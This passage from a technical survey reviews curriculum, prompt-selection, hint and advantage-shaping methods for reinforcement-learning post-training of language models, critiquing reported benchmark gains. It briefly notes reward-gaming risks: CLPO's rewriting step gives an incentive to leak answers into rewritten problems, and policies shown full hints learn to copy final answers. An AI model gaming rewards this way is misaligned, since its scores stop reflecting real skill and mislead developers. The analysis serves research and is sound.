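By round 2, prompt C has a pass rate of 50%, so an adaptive rule would skip B. It would reach D in round 3 and then need harder prompts. The example exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a real policy would learn more slowly as it received fewer informative groups. If the policy learns half as fast as planned, D has a pass rate of only 16% when the schedule reaches it.

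Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems whose difficulty rose at a constant rate. The problems became harder faster than the model improved, and the average reward fell from well above 0.5 to below it and kept falling.

Training can also change which prompts are harder than others. *Learning Like Humans* (2025) calls this *Difficulty Shift* and reports that a ranking based on the initial model becomes less accurate as training moves the policy away from that model. It proposes re-ranking only the next batch with the current policy, which takes less compute than re-ranking the whole dataset.

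### Moving the target with recent reward

The method of Shi and colleagues, AdaRFT, keeps fixed difficulty scores but adjusts how hard the next batch should be. Each problem's score is the percentage of 128 attempts that a reference model failed. A training step works as follows:

1. Select the 1,024 problems whose scores are closest to the target difficulty $D$.
2. Generate answers, compute the average reward $\bar{R}$ and update the policy.
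3. Move the target to $D + 50\tanh\big(2(\bar{R} - 0.5)\big)$, keeping it between the lowest and highest allowed scores.

With a target of 20 and an average reward of 0.7, the next target is 39. If the average reward then drops to 0.35, the target falls to about 24.

A batch can have an average reward of 0.5 but lack informative groups, as in the split batch described earlier, and the target then does not change. This is unlikely if the difficulty scores fit the policy well, but more likely if they come from human labels or a different model.

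The table shows the average accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models on six benchmarks after 100 steps of PPO. The models were trained on 10,000 mathematics problems that were mostly hard, mostly easy or evenly spread in difficulty. The last column excludes AMC and AIME, two competition tests with 70 problems in total.

| Model and training problems | PPO | Fixed schedule | AdaRFT | AdaRFT's lead over PPO, four larger tests |
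|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B, mostly hard | 37.4% | 37.2% | 40.5% | 2.0 points |
| Math-1.5B, even | 37.2% | 37.3% | 41.1% | 0.8 points |
| Math-1.5B, mostly easy | 38.5% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 0.1 points |
| 7B, mostly hard | 44.2% | 45.5% | 46.8% | 0.7 points |
| 7B, even | 44.7% | 44.3% | 46.9% | 0.3 points |
| 7B, mostly easy | 45.1% | 43.5% | 45.9% | 0.2 points |

AdaRFT led in every row, but most of its lead came from the two small tests. The paper describes the AMC scores as averages over eight answers per problem, yet all 24 scores are multiples of 2.5 points, as expected from a single answer to each of 40 problems. Each configuration had only one training run. On the larger tests, only the small model trained on mostly hard problems gained more than a point, and this is also the setting where sparse rewards should hurt plain PPO most.

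Shi and colleagues put more emphasis on speed, reporting that PPO needed 27% to 72% more steps to match the accuracy AdaRFT had reached partway through training. This comparison leaves out the 1.28 million rollouts used to score the problems' difficulty. If training used one answer per prompt, as in the published algorithm, 100 steps took about 102,000 rollouts. Using difficulty scores is therefore worthwhile only if a developer reuses them for many runs, already has them, or settles for estimates that take less compute. An AdaRFT run that used GPT-4o's difficulty ratings also beat PPO, but by a smaller margin.

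### Choosing among difficulty classes

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, treat the choice of difficulty as a *bandit problem*, in which a player repeatedly picks among options with unknown and changing payoffs. Each option in their method, SEC, is a class of prompts, such as one difficulty level. The payoff is the average absolute advantage $\bar{a}_c$ of the rollouts from class $c$. SEC keeps a running score for each class and samples classes with a softmax:

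$$Q_c \leftarrow \alpha\,\bar{a}_c + (1-\alpha)\,Q_c, \qquad \Pr(c) \propto e^{Q_c/\tau}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly older results lose weight, and a higher $\tau$ makes sampling more even across classes. With binary rewards and large GRPO groups, the mean absolute advantage is twice the standard deviation of the reward, which gives 0.44 at a pass rate of 95% and 0.92 at 30%. With $\tau = 0.4$ and only these two classes, SEC would sample the 30% class about 77% of the time. Because SEC measures advantages within each prompt's group, a class made up only of always-solved and never-solved prompts scores zero, so SEC avoids AdaRFT's problem with average rewards.

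The puzzle experiments also gave a reward of 0.1 to wrong answers in the correct format. As in the filtering experiments by Bae and colleagues, differences in formatting alone can then produce large advantages in groups where every answer is wrong. SEC could therefore favor a class from which the policy learns only formatting.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on the three easier levels of each puzzle and tested them on the hardest. For mathematics, they trained on MATH and tested on other benchmarks, including AIME.

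| Test | Model | Random order | Easy to hard | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 3B | 47.9% | 32.1% | 54.2% |
| Countdown | 7B | 56.6% | 44.2% | 55.5% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 3B | 28.5% | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| Zebra | 7B | 32.1% | 31.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 3B | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% |
| ARC-1D | 7B | 43.6% | 42.8% | 41.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 3B | 7.5% | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 7B | 13.8% | 15.0% | 17.5% |

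Across the tests on familiar difficulty levels and the other mathematics benchmarks, SEC beat random order in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the easy-to-hard order did so in seven. SEC's advantage was less consistent for the larger model, which could already solve more of the hard problems. The gain on AIME for the 3B model was less than one problem.

Parashar and colleagues ran SEC as a baseline and got a less favorable result. On hard Blocksworld and Countdown problems, it scored 0.3 to 20.4 points below plain GRPO with both of their models. On hard MATH problems, it scored 2.3 points above plain GRPO with one model and 11.1 points above with the other, but plain GRPO had left the second model worse than before training. They report that SEC needs careful tuning for each model and dataset.

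### Matching individual prompts to the policy

Kong and colleagues estimate difficulty for each prompt instead of each class. Their method, CDAS, gives the policy a competence $C$ and each prompt a difficulty $D$, both starting at zero, and predicts a pass rate of $1/(1+e^{-(C-D)})$. Whenever the policy attempts a prompt, CDAS subtracts the observed pass rate from the predicted one, and $D$ is the average of these differences so far. If the first prediction is 50% and the policy solves one of eight attempts, $D$ becomes 0.375. $C$ is the negative of the average $D$ over all prompts. CDAS fills half of each batch with the prompts whose $D$ is closest above $C$ and the other half with those whose $D$ is closest below it.

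CDAS favors prompts with a lower pass rate as the policy gets stronger, rather than always aiming for 50%. Once the estimates settle, a prompt with $D = C$ has a pass rate of $0.5 - C$. If the policy solves 20% of its training attempts on average across all prompts, $C$ is about −0.2 and CDAS favors prompts with a pass rate near 70%. At an average of 80%, it favors those near 30%.

Qwen2.5-7B trained on MATH with CDAS averaged 45.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, the highest of the five sampling methods compared, which included random sampling and an easy-to-hard order. CDAS also reduced step time by 57% compared with dynamic sampling.

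Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, train a value model alongside the policy to predict which prompts have intermediate difficulty. This lets their method, PCL, select prompts without extra rollouts. In their experiments, prompts with a pass rate of about 50% were the most sample-efficient. *VCRL* (2025) instead measures the variance of rewards within each group after sampling, removes prompts that are too easy or too hard, and keeps high-variance prompts in a memory bank for later use. Like other filters that act after generation, it spends compute on generating groups that it then rejects.

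*Actor-Curator* (2026) compares SEC and PCL with uniform sampling and its own learned curriculum, which did best on most benchmarks. The comparison uses each method's peak score within 100 steps, which favors methods that improve early or score high on one evaluation by chance.

Another option is to rewrite the prompts. In Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' *CLPO* (2025), the policy simplifies problems it mostly fails and rephrases those it solves about half the time, keeping the original answer. Across eight benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained with CLPO scored on average 10.2 points higher than with GRPO and 7.8 points higher than with DAPO. The rewriting step receives a positive advantage when the new version raises accuracy, which also creates an incentive to reveal the answer in the rewritten problem.

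### Why easier tasks might save samples

Suppose a problem needs ten steps and the policy gets each right half the time, independently. It then solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts on average. If training instead starts with one-step problems and adds a step whenever the policy has mastered the previous ones, each stage has an initial pass rate of 50%, so finding one correct answer at every stage takes about 20 rollouts in total. For $n$ steps, the expected number of rollouts is about $2n$ instead of $2^n$.

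*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of reasoning, that a curriculum saves samples if and only if the combined difficulty of its stages is at most a constant multiple of the final task's difficulty for the initial policy. Under such conditions, *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* shows that a curriculum can reduce the number of samples from exponential to polynomial. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) develops a theory for curricula in which the model guides its own data selection.

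These savings depend on how the tasks are related. In the example, long problems reuse the steps of short ones, and the policy keeps what it has learned. If mastering nine-step problems did not help with the ten-step problem, the last stage would still take 1,024 attempts, and the earlier stages would only add more attempts.

Parashar and colleagues' theorem assumes that the earlier stages reduce the number of samples the hard task needs. Let $M$ be the number of samples the hard task needs after those stages. The theorem assumes that each earlier stage needs a constant fraction of the samples of the next, and that training on the hard task alone needs $mM$ samples, with $m > 1$. It does not derive $m$ from the tasks. In their example with three stages, the curriculum needs $1.77M$ samples and direct training $1.8M$, a saving of 2%. The theorem's error bound also includes the differences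 between the stages' optimal solutions, which more samples don't reduce.

Theoretical analyses usually compare a curriculum with training on the hard task alone. In the example, an equal mix of all ten lengths would also avoid the exponential number of rollouts. A tenth of the rollouts would go to the length that the policy is ready to learn, so finding one success at each successive length would take about 200 rollouts. That is ten times as many as with the ideal curriculum, but far fewer than the 1,024 for the hard task alone, and the mix requires no schedule.

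Parashar and colleagues' results support including easy prompts in training. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, training on hard Blocksworld problems alone left accuracy at zero on every level. Adding medium and easy problems did not improve accuracy on hard problems, but adding trivial problems as well raised it to 21.1%. On MATH, training on all four levels instead of hard problems alone raised hard accuracy from 38.2% to 46.3%. On Countdown, the same change left hard accuracy at 18.1%. All of these runs mixed their levels equally, so the gains did not come from ordering problems by difficulty.

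### Comparisons with uniform sampling

The best-controlled test of problem order found no reliable benefit. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on two kinds of generated arithmetic problems and on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. They compared uniform sampling with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed-range schedules, giving each the same number of updates. They trained the models on easier problems and tested them on harder ones of the same kind. The table shows accuracy on the hardest arithmetic problems after GRPO.

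| Problem type | Model | Before training | Uniform | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 11 or more steps | Llama-3.2-1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Chain of 11 or more steps | Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Chain of 11 or more steps | Qwen3-0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Chain of 11 or more steps | Qwen3-1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Sum of 16 or more parts | Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| Sum of 16 or more parts | Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 87% | 85% |
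| Sum of 16 or more parts | Qwen3-0.6B | 51% | 59% | 58% |

Reinforcement learning often helped a great deal, but the order of the problems made almost no difference. The other schedules and supervised finetuning gave similar results. These problems should suit a curriculum well, since the hard ones consist of the same operations as the easy ones.

Most of the models could already solve many of the training problems, so sparse rewards were rarely an obstacle. Llama-3.2-1B was a partial exception, initially solving only 4% to 10% of the harder training problems with sums of parts, but training with uniform sampling raised this to 94% or more. Mordig and colleagues note that a curriculum might still speed up learning without changing the final result, and that results might differ for larger models or less artificial problems.

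Chen and colleagues found that training on Countdown problems in hard-to-easy order led to much worse generalization than random sampling. One possible reason is that a policy wastes its early updates if it starts with problems it almost never solves.

*Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) reports a different winner on each of three tasks:

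| Task | Curriculum | Mix | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| iGSM (generated arithmetic) | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Code | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

The paper attributes such differences to how training at one difficulty affects performance at the others. If this is right, a developer can't choose a schedule using difficulty labels alone.

### Forgetting and narrow data

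Training on one level at a time can damage earlier skills. When Parashar and colleagues trained a Qwen model this way, its accuracy on trivial Countdown problems was 57.7%, compared with 96.1% for the equal mix. On trivial Blocksworld problems, it was 46.0%, compared with 98.0%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained the same way, solved every trivial Blocksworld problem and none at the other levels, so it apparently never got beyond the first stage.

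Adaptive methods can also reduce the variety of training problems. AdaRFT always selects the problems closest to its target difficulty, so if the target barely moves, it will select many of the same problems again. Shi and colleagues suggested sampling around the target instead, but did not test this.

Ending training with hard problems may not help either. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 40,000 mathematics problems, which brought its average on five benchmarks to 65.0%. They then continued with 5,700 problems that the trained model had failed 20 times in a row. Training on these alone lowered the average to 63.6%, and training on a mixture of easy and hard problems lowered it to 63.1%. Most of the decline came from AIME, which has only 30 problems, so the results are stronger evidence that the extra training didn't help than that it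 did harm. Only adding partial solutions to the hard prompts raised the average, to 67.0%.

When training covers several domains, choosing among them may matter more than ordering problems by difficulty. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, Zebra and ARC-1D together, and gave each combination of puzzle and level its own SEC class. Under random sampling, accuracy on hard Countdown problems collapsed midway through training, while SEC stayed stable. At the best checkpoints, accuracy with SEC was higher by 5.8 points on hard Zebra puzzles, 7.6 on ARC-1D and 1.0 on Countdown. Wu and colleagues had earlier found, by contrast, that favoring tasks with larger gradients usually lowered average accuracy. One difference is that SEC compares advantages instead of gradient norms.

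### Claims of gains beyond the base model

Ordinary reinforcement learning often makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, without increasing the number it can solve in many attempts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report that a curriculum can do both. They sample up to 256 answers per problem with each of three random seeds and average the position of the first correct one:

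| Band | Average position of the first correct answer |
|---|---|
| Easy | 1 |
| Medium | 2 to 8 |
| Hard | 9 to 32 |
| Frontier | 33 to 256 |
| Beyond | None within 256 |

In each round, a stronger teacher model then writes solutions to ten Frontier and ten Beyond problems, and the policy learns from them by supervised finetuning. Next, the policy trains with GRPO on a range of bands chosen to include enough solvable problems while moving toward the hardest. The team repeats the procedure three times, measuring the bands again at the start of each round.

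The team tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the untrained models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Pass@1 also rose for every model.

The comparison with ordinary GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the curriculum, because the policy also learned from the teacher's solutions. There were only twenty solutions per round, but even a little supervised training can make rewards much less sparse, as earlier sections described. The curriculum also needs up to 768 rollouts per problem in each round just to sort the problems.

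Pass@256 can also rise because very rare solutions become more common, since a model with a 0.2% pass rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time. The bands are also noisy. With a single seed, a problem with a 1% pass rate would be placed in Frontier 65% of the time, in an easier band 27% of the time, and in Beyond 8% of the time.

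## Getting a signal from prompts whose answers all score the same

The methods described so far keep zero-variance groups out of training, so the policy learns nothing from the prompts that produce them. The policy never solves some of these prompts, and those may be the ones most worth learning. To get a signal from them, a trainer can change how the policy samples, what the prompt contains, what the reward measures or how the advantage is computed.

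### Impossible prompts and rare successes

Eight wrong answers look the same whether the pass rate is 0 or 1%, but more sampling helps only in the second case. The number of rollouts $n$ that gives a 95% chance of at least one success satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Pass rate | Rollouts for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
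| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

A pass rate of exactly zero is unusual. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a correct answer is possible unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, the length limit is too short, or the reference answer is wrong. But in practice, a pass rate of one in a billion is no better than zero.

One success among 299 rollouts doesn't produce a large update either. The standard deviation of the group's rewards is 0.058, compared with 0.5 for an even split of successes and failures.

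### Larger and more varied groups

In *Each Prompt Matters*, the Shopee LLM Team (2025) trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, a scale at which discarding rollouts wastes especially large amounts of compute. The team removed prompts that smaller models nearly always solved and then increased the group size, which reduced the zero-variance rate by 17%. But when the total number of rollouts is fixed, larger groups don't increase the number of informative groups.

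The team also penalized overlong and repetitive answers. This gives wrong answers different rewards, but in a group where every answer is wrong, it can only teach the policy to make its wrong answers shorter and less repetitive. About 5% of groups still had zero reward variance after these changes.

Another option is to make the answers more varied by adjusting the sampling temperature. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* reports that this improved average and majority-vote accuracy in mathematics. But on a prompt the policy has mastered, some of the resulting mistakes would hardly ever occur at its normal temperature.

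In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get more varied solutions by having a weaker model, Llama-3.2-1B or Gemma-2-2B, write the beginning. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then finishes the solution. They cut each partial solution where the policy's uncertainty drops most sharply from one step to the next, because by then the policy has adapted to the unfamiliar text. Only 20% of prompts include a partial solution, so the policy still trains on solving problems from the start.

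These beginnings reduced the share of groups with identical rewards, especially early in training. They also lowered the average training reward, since a small model's first steps are often unhelpful. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the method beat plain GRPO in most settings, by a margin that grew with the number of attempts per problem.

### Hints and partial solutions

When successes are very rare, a hint can save many more rollouts than a larger group. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, work out when it does. Suppose the policy makes $K$ attempts without a hint and then $K_g$ attempts with one. If each unhinted attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and each hinted one with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success is

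$$1 - (1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g}.$$

Without hints, the chance of at least one success in the same number of attempts is $1-(1-p)^{K+K_g}$. The hint raises this chance exactly when $s > p$. With four unhinted and four hinted attempts, $p = 1\%$ and $s = 20\%$, the chance is 61%, compared with 8% for eight unhinted attempts.

This condition covers only the search for a correct answer. Ordinary GRPO on a hinted prompt raises the probability of the answer *given the hint*, and the hint won't be there when someone uses the model. Whether the model also improves without the hint depends on how it generalizes.

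The method of Phan and colleagues, RGPO, deals with this directly:

1. The policy attempts every problem without hints for one pass through the data.
2. If all attempts at a problem fail, the next pass reveals one more piece of its reference solution. If any attempt succeeds, the next pass hides one piece again.
3. The policy keeps attempting each problem without the hint, and these attempts supply the ordinary reinforcement learning update.
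4. When a hinted answer earns a higher reward than every unhinted one, supervised finetuning trains the policy to give that answer to the original prompt, without the hint.

With four unhinted attempts per pass, hints tend to shrink once the pass rate exceeds about 16%. In a simplified model with two possible responses and an initial pass rate of $p_0$, Phan and colleagues prove that the expected time to reach a given pass rate grows like $\log(1/p_0)$ with RGPO and at least like $1/p_0$ without hints. The advantage comes from RGPO's fourth step, supervised finetuning, as in the analysis by Razin and colleagues.

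A simulation tested the transfer. Each hard problem required four difficult decisions drawn from eight types, and the reference solutions were always wrong about three of those types. The table shows accuracy on new hard problems without hints.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning plus supervised training on the reference solutions | 12.8% |
| Full solution always visible | About 1%, the level of chance |
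| RGPO | 99.5% |

The policy that always saw the full solution learned to copy the final answer from it. The policy trained with supervision on the references learned their errors. If the four decisions are independent, only 15% of hard problems avoid all three faulty types, which is close to the accuracy in the table. RGPO accepted an average of 7.4 hinted answers per run. That was enough because the same decisions recurred across problems, which may not happen in real training data.

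Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with eight rollouts per prompt, four of them hinted.

| Method | Average of four mathematics tests | Average of three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.1% | 28.3% |
| GRPO | 19.7% | 28.3% |
| QuestA (adds partial solutions to hard prompts) | 19.5% | 28.6% |
| BREAD (branches from parts of expert solutions) | 20.6% | 28.8% |
| LUFFY (learns from complete expert solutions) | 18.6% | 25.3% |
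| HINT (gives heuristic hints) | 21.8% | 29.9% |
| RGPO | 26.8% | 32.2% |

RGPO beat GRPO by 11.2 points on MATH-500 and 9.9 on Minerva, but by only 0.8 on the 2024 AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests. The hints apparently helped most with problems of moderate difficulty.

The team also trained models that read images. When the full hint was always visible, training reward rose quickly and the answers shrank to a few tokens, but accuracy without the hint stayed poor. For a 2-billion-parameter model, RGPO matched GRPO's final accuracy in about a third of the steps, although each RGPO step included extra hinted rollouts.

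### Rewards for partial progress

Rewarding intermediate steps can give wrong answers different scores. Suppose a problem has five steps, and an answer has a 50% chance of completing each step if it completed all the earlier ones. The pass rate is then 3.1%, so 78% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer. If the reward is instead the number of steps completed, all eight answers score the same in only 0.4% of groups.

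Clay and colleagues rewarded partial progress on the AIME problem whose answer is 117. A language model judge checked each solution for five key steps, and the reward grew exponentially with the number it found. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training with the all-or-nothing reward and 92.2% after training with the step rewards. The policy combined partial arguments into solutions that differed from the reference. They trained and tested the policy on one problem with a carefully designed reward, so the experiment shows that the sparse reward was the obstacle but doesn't measure how well the skill transfers.

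Step rewards did not help a version of the model that the researchers had first trained to avoid the solution. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never reached the correct answer in 128 attempts. Partial credit can also reward near misses too highly. In the film-quotation task, rewarding similarity to the quotation raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate to nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the exact-match reward. But the exact-match reward worked better for a model that already produced the quotation fairly often, probably because the similarity reward scored close approximations almost as high as the exact words.

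### Advantages without a comparison

It is also possible to leave the rewards alone and assign a nonzero advantage to groups that have no spread. The simplest rule gives each answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of $-c$. Such a group occurs with probability $(1-p)^G$, and the average score vector of its answers is $m_-$. Since $(1-p)\,m_- = -p\,m_+$, as shown earlier, the expected update from these groups is

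$$-c\,(1-p)^G\, m_- = c\,(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

On average, the penalty raises the pass rate $p$ if it is already above zero, but at $p = 0$ the update is pure noise.

The penalty also adds mostly noise at low pass rates. With $p = 1\%$, groups of eight and the noise assumptions used earlier for lopsided groups, setting $c = 1$ adds 36% to GRPO's expected update and multiplies the typical size of the noise by 3.6. Setting $c = 0.1$ adds 4% to the expected update and 6% to the noise.

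Suppose a policy has a separate logit for each answer, and it gives one wrong answer 30% of the time and correct answers 1% of the time. If training lowers the wrong answer's probability to 20% and the other answers share the difference in proportion to their probabilities, the pass rate rises only to 1.14%, because nearly all of the difference goes to other wrong answers.

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, therefore vary the advantage from token to token. Their method, RL-ZVP, uses the entropy $H_t$ of the policy's prediction at each position $t$, which is high where the policy is unsure how to continue:

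$$A_t = \begin{cases} \alpha H_t & \text{if every answer is correct,} \\ -\alpha\,(H_{\max} - H_t) & \text{if every answer is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

Here $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy in the answer. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a token with entropy 2 gets an advantage of 0.2 in an all-correct group. In an all-wrong group, if $H_{\max} = 3$, the same token gets −0.1 and a token with entropy 0 gets −0.3. The idea is to reinforce decision points in correct answers and penalize them less in wrong ones, so that the policy can try them again.

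The expected update doesn't quite match this intention. If we ignore the division of the loss by answer length, the contribution of $H_t$ averages to zero, because $H_t$ is fixed before the policy draws token $t$ and so acts like a baseline. The expected first update is therefore zero on a prompt the policy always solves. On a prompt it never solves, only the $-\alpha H_{\max}$ term remains, which makes answers containing a very uncertain token less likely. Dividing by length also gives longer wrong answers a smaller penalty per token. Entropy fell and answers grew longer in the experiments, although other parts of the training could also have caused this.

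Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH and Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO's problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with the number of rollouts in parentheses.

| Method | 1.7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% (172,000) | 49.9% (541,000) |
| Dynamic sampling, similar rollout budget | 30.6% (172,000) | 35.1% (827,000) |
| Dynamic sampling, same number of updates | 32.9% (422,000) | 49.6% (2,859,000) |
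| RL-ZVP | 33.9% (172,000) | 55.1% (541,000) |

GRPO is the fairest comparison because it used the same number of rollouts and updates as RL-ZVP. Excluding the small AMC and AIME tests, RL-ZVP leads GRPO by 1.6 points on the smaller model and 5.4 on the 8B model. Part of the 5.4-point lead may come from stability, since GRPO's accuracy dropped sharply early in the 8B run and RL-ZVP's did not.

Removing parts of the method on the smaller model gave these averages over three benchmarks:

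| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RL-ZVP | 49.9% |
| No updates from all-wrong groups | 47.8% |
| No updates from all-correct groups | 47.3% |
| Advantages of +1 and −1 instead of entropy | 46.9% |
| GRPO | 46.8% |

Because the fourth row also changes the size of the advantages, it doesn't establish that entropy is essential. RL-ZVP is sensitive to that size, with accuracy of 46.8% at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 45.8% at $\alpha = 0.3$. A constant advantage of ±0.1 would have been a better control.

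Two papers compared RL-ZVP with methods that use other signals. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained only on zero-variance groups and replaced entropy with a measure of disagreement meant to track whether each token is correct, which improved on RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compared RL-ZVP with ReLIFT, which periodically finetunes the policy on a stronger model's solutions to the hardest questions. Access to correct solutions gave ReLIFT no consistent advantage. With Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, it scored 0.9 to 1.1 points higher than RL-ZVP on image tests but 0.4 to 1.1 points lower on text and video tests.

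### How unsolved prompts become solved

If some wrong answers indicate that a success is near, a trainer could treat them differently from the rest. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for such a sign by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps. More of the policy's uncertainty came early in wrong answers to problems that it soon solved than in wrong answers to problems that it didn't.

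They also continued training twice from the same checkpoint, changing only the random sampling, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 answers was correct. These are averages over three runs on the training problems:

| Continuation | Newly solved | No longer solved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More early uncertainty | 120 | 116 | 4 |
| Less early uncertainty | 118 | 103 | 15 |

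Zhu and colleagues consider the first continuation better because it solved more new problems, but it also lost more previously solved ones. On Math-Beyond, a benchmark of hard problems, it did better, newly solving 12 problems compared with 8.3 for the other continuation, while both lost the same number.

The near balance between gains and losses suggests that many of these transitions are sampling noise. A problem with a constant pass rate of 1% has a 53% chance of no success in 64 attempts and a 47% chance of at least one in the next 64, so it would appear to go from unsolved to solved 25% of the time without any learning. Early uncertainty may therefore identify problems whose pass rate is already slightly above zero, which would still be useful.

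In all-wrong groups, the team's method, NAPO, ranks the answers by how much of their uncertainty comes in the first 20% of the text. It penalizes the highest-ranked most, on the theory that the policy is easiest to redirect there. This is odd if the pattern is a sign that success is near, since the expected update makes answers with that pattern less likely.

| Test | Untrained, pass@256 | GRPO, pass@256 | NAPO, pass@256 | GRPO, pass@1 | NAPO, pass@1 |
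|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 28.3% | 29.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 13.5% | 12.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 73.5% | 71.4% |
| Math-Beyond | 39.8% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 13.4% | 13.5% |

The gains in pass@256 on the two AIME tests were three problems on one and two on the other. On Math-Beyond, the untrained model still solved the most problems in 256 attempts. Results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were mixed, with a decline on the 2025 AIME.

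The controls are more informative about the risk of penalizing wrong answers. When the team gave every answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of −0.1, pass@1 on the 2024 AIME was about 20 points lower than with NAPO. The score was close to the untrained model's 8.6% and far below that of GRPO, which ignores these groups. The noise calculation above doesn't predict this much damage from a small penalty, and each method had only one training run. Heckel and colleagues, by contrast, found that much larger uniform penalties helped on TinyZero.

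### Prompts the policy always solves

A prompt with a pass rate of 97% gives an informative group of 16 only 39% of the time, and those groups usually contain a single mistake. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, make mistakes more common by starting the policy partway through one. They tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which solved 82.6% of MATH's training problems:

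1. Sample 128 answers to each of the 7,500 problems and select the 2,147 problems with 121 to 127 correct answers.
2. Take one wrong answer to each selected problem and cut it off after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length.
3. Measure how often the policy still reaches the correct answer from each of these nine beginnings, and keep the one with a success rate closest to 50%.
4. Train with Dr. GRPO on the problem followed by this beginning.

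The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| All of MATH | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems, unchanged | 40.7% |
| MATH problems with at most 120 of 128 correct | 41.7% |
| 2,147 new problems with pass rates near 50% | 44.0% |
| The nearly solved problems with mistaken beginnings | 44.5% |
| Mistaken beginnings plus the less-solved MATH problems | 42.3% |

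Comparing the third and sixth rows isolates the effect of the mistaken beginnings, which added 3.8 points on the same problems. The method did about as well as collecting new problems of medium difficulty. The gain was smaller on MATH500, where the method scored 86.6%, compared with 86.0% after training on the less-solved MATH problems. It is unclear why adding those problems to the mix lowered the average.

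The policy wrote the mistaken beginning itself, so it resembles something the policy will encounter in use, which a hint does not. The trained model was better at recovering from wrong partial solutions but benefited less from correct ones, apparently because it had learned to depart from the reasoning it was given.

The initial measurement took 960,000 rollouts, while one pass through the selected problems with 16 rollouts each takes about 34,000. A developer could avoid most of those initial rollouts by collecting mistakes during ordinary training. Cutting every wrong answer at half its length, without measuring success rates, worked nearly as well (44.3%). When progress stopped, collecting new mistakes from the updated policy brought further gains.

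### Agents that almost never succeed

All-wrong groups are especially common when an agent has to take many correct actions before it earns any reward. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-8B to repair software, rewarding it only if the repaired code passed the tests. On 2,858 of the 3,200 training tasks, the initial policy's average success rate was at most 0.5%. With eight attempts per group, at least 96% of the groups for these tasks would contain no success. Filtering out those groups would waste a lot of computation, since a single attempt by the related Qwen3.5-9B took about 84 turns on average.

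The SPLICE method assumes that a failed attempt often goes wrong at one point. When every attempt in a group fails, a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, reads one attempt along with the test results and chooses where to resume. It writes three short alternatives from that point, each at most 30% as long as an average attempt. The policy then finishes the task three times from each alternative. SPLICE discards alternatives that never lead to a success and trains the policy on the rest by supervised finetuning, with more weight on those that lead to success more often.

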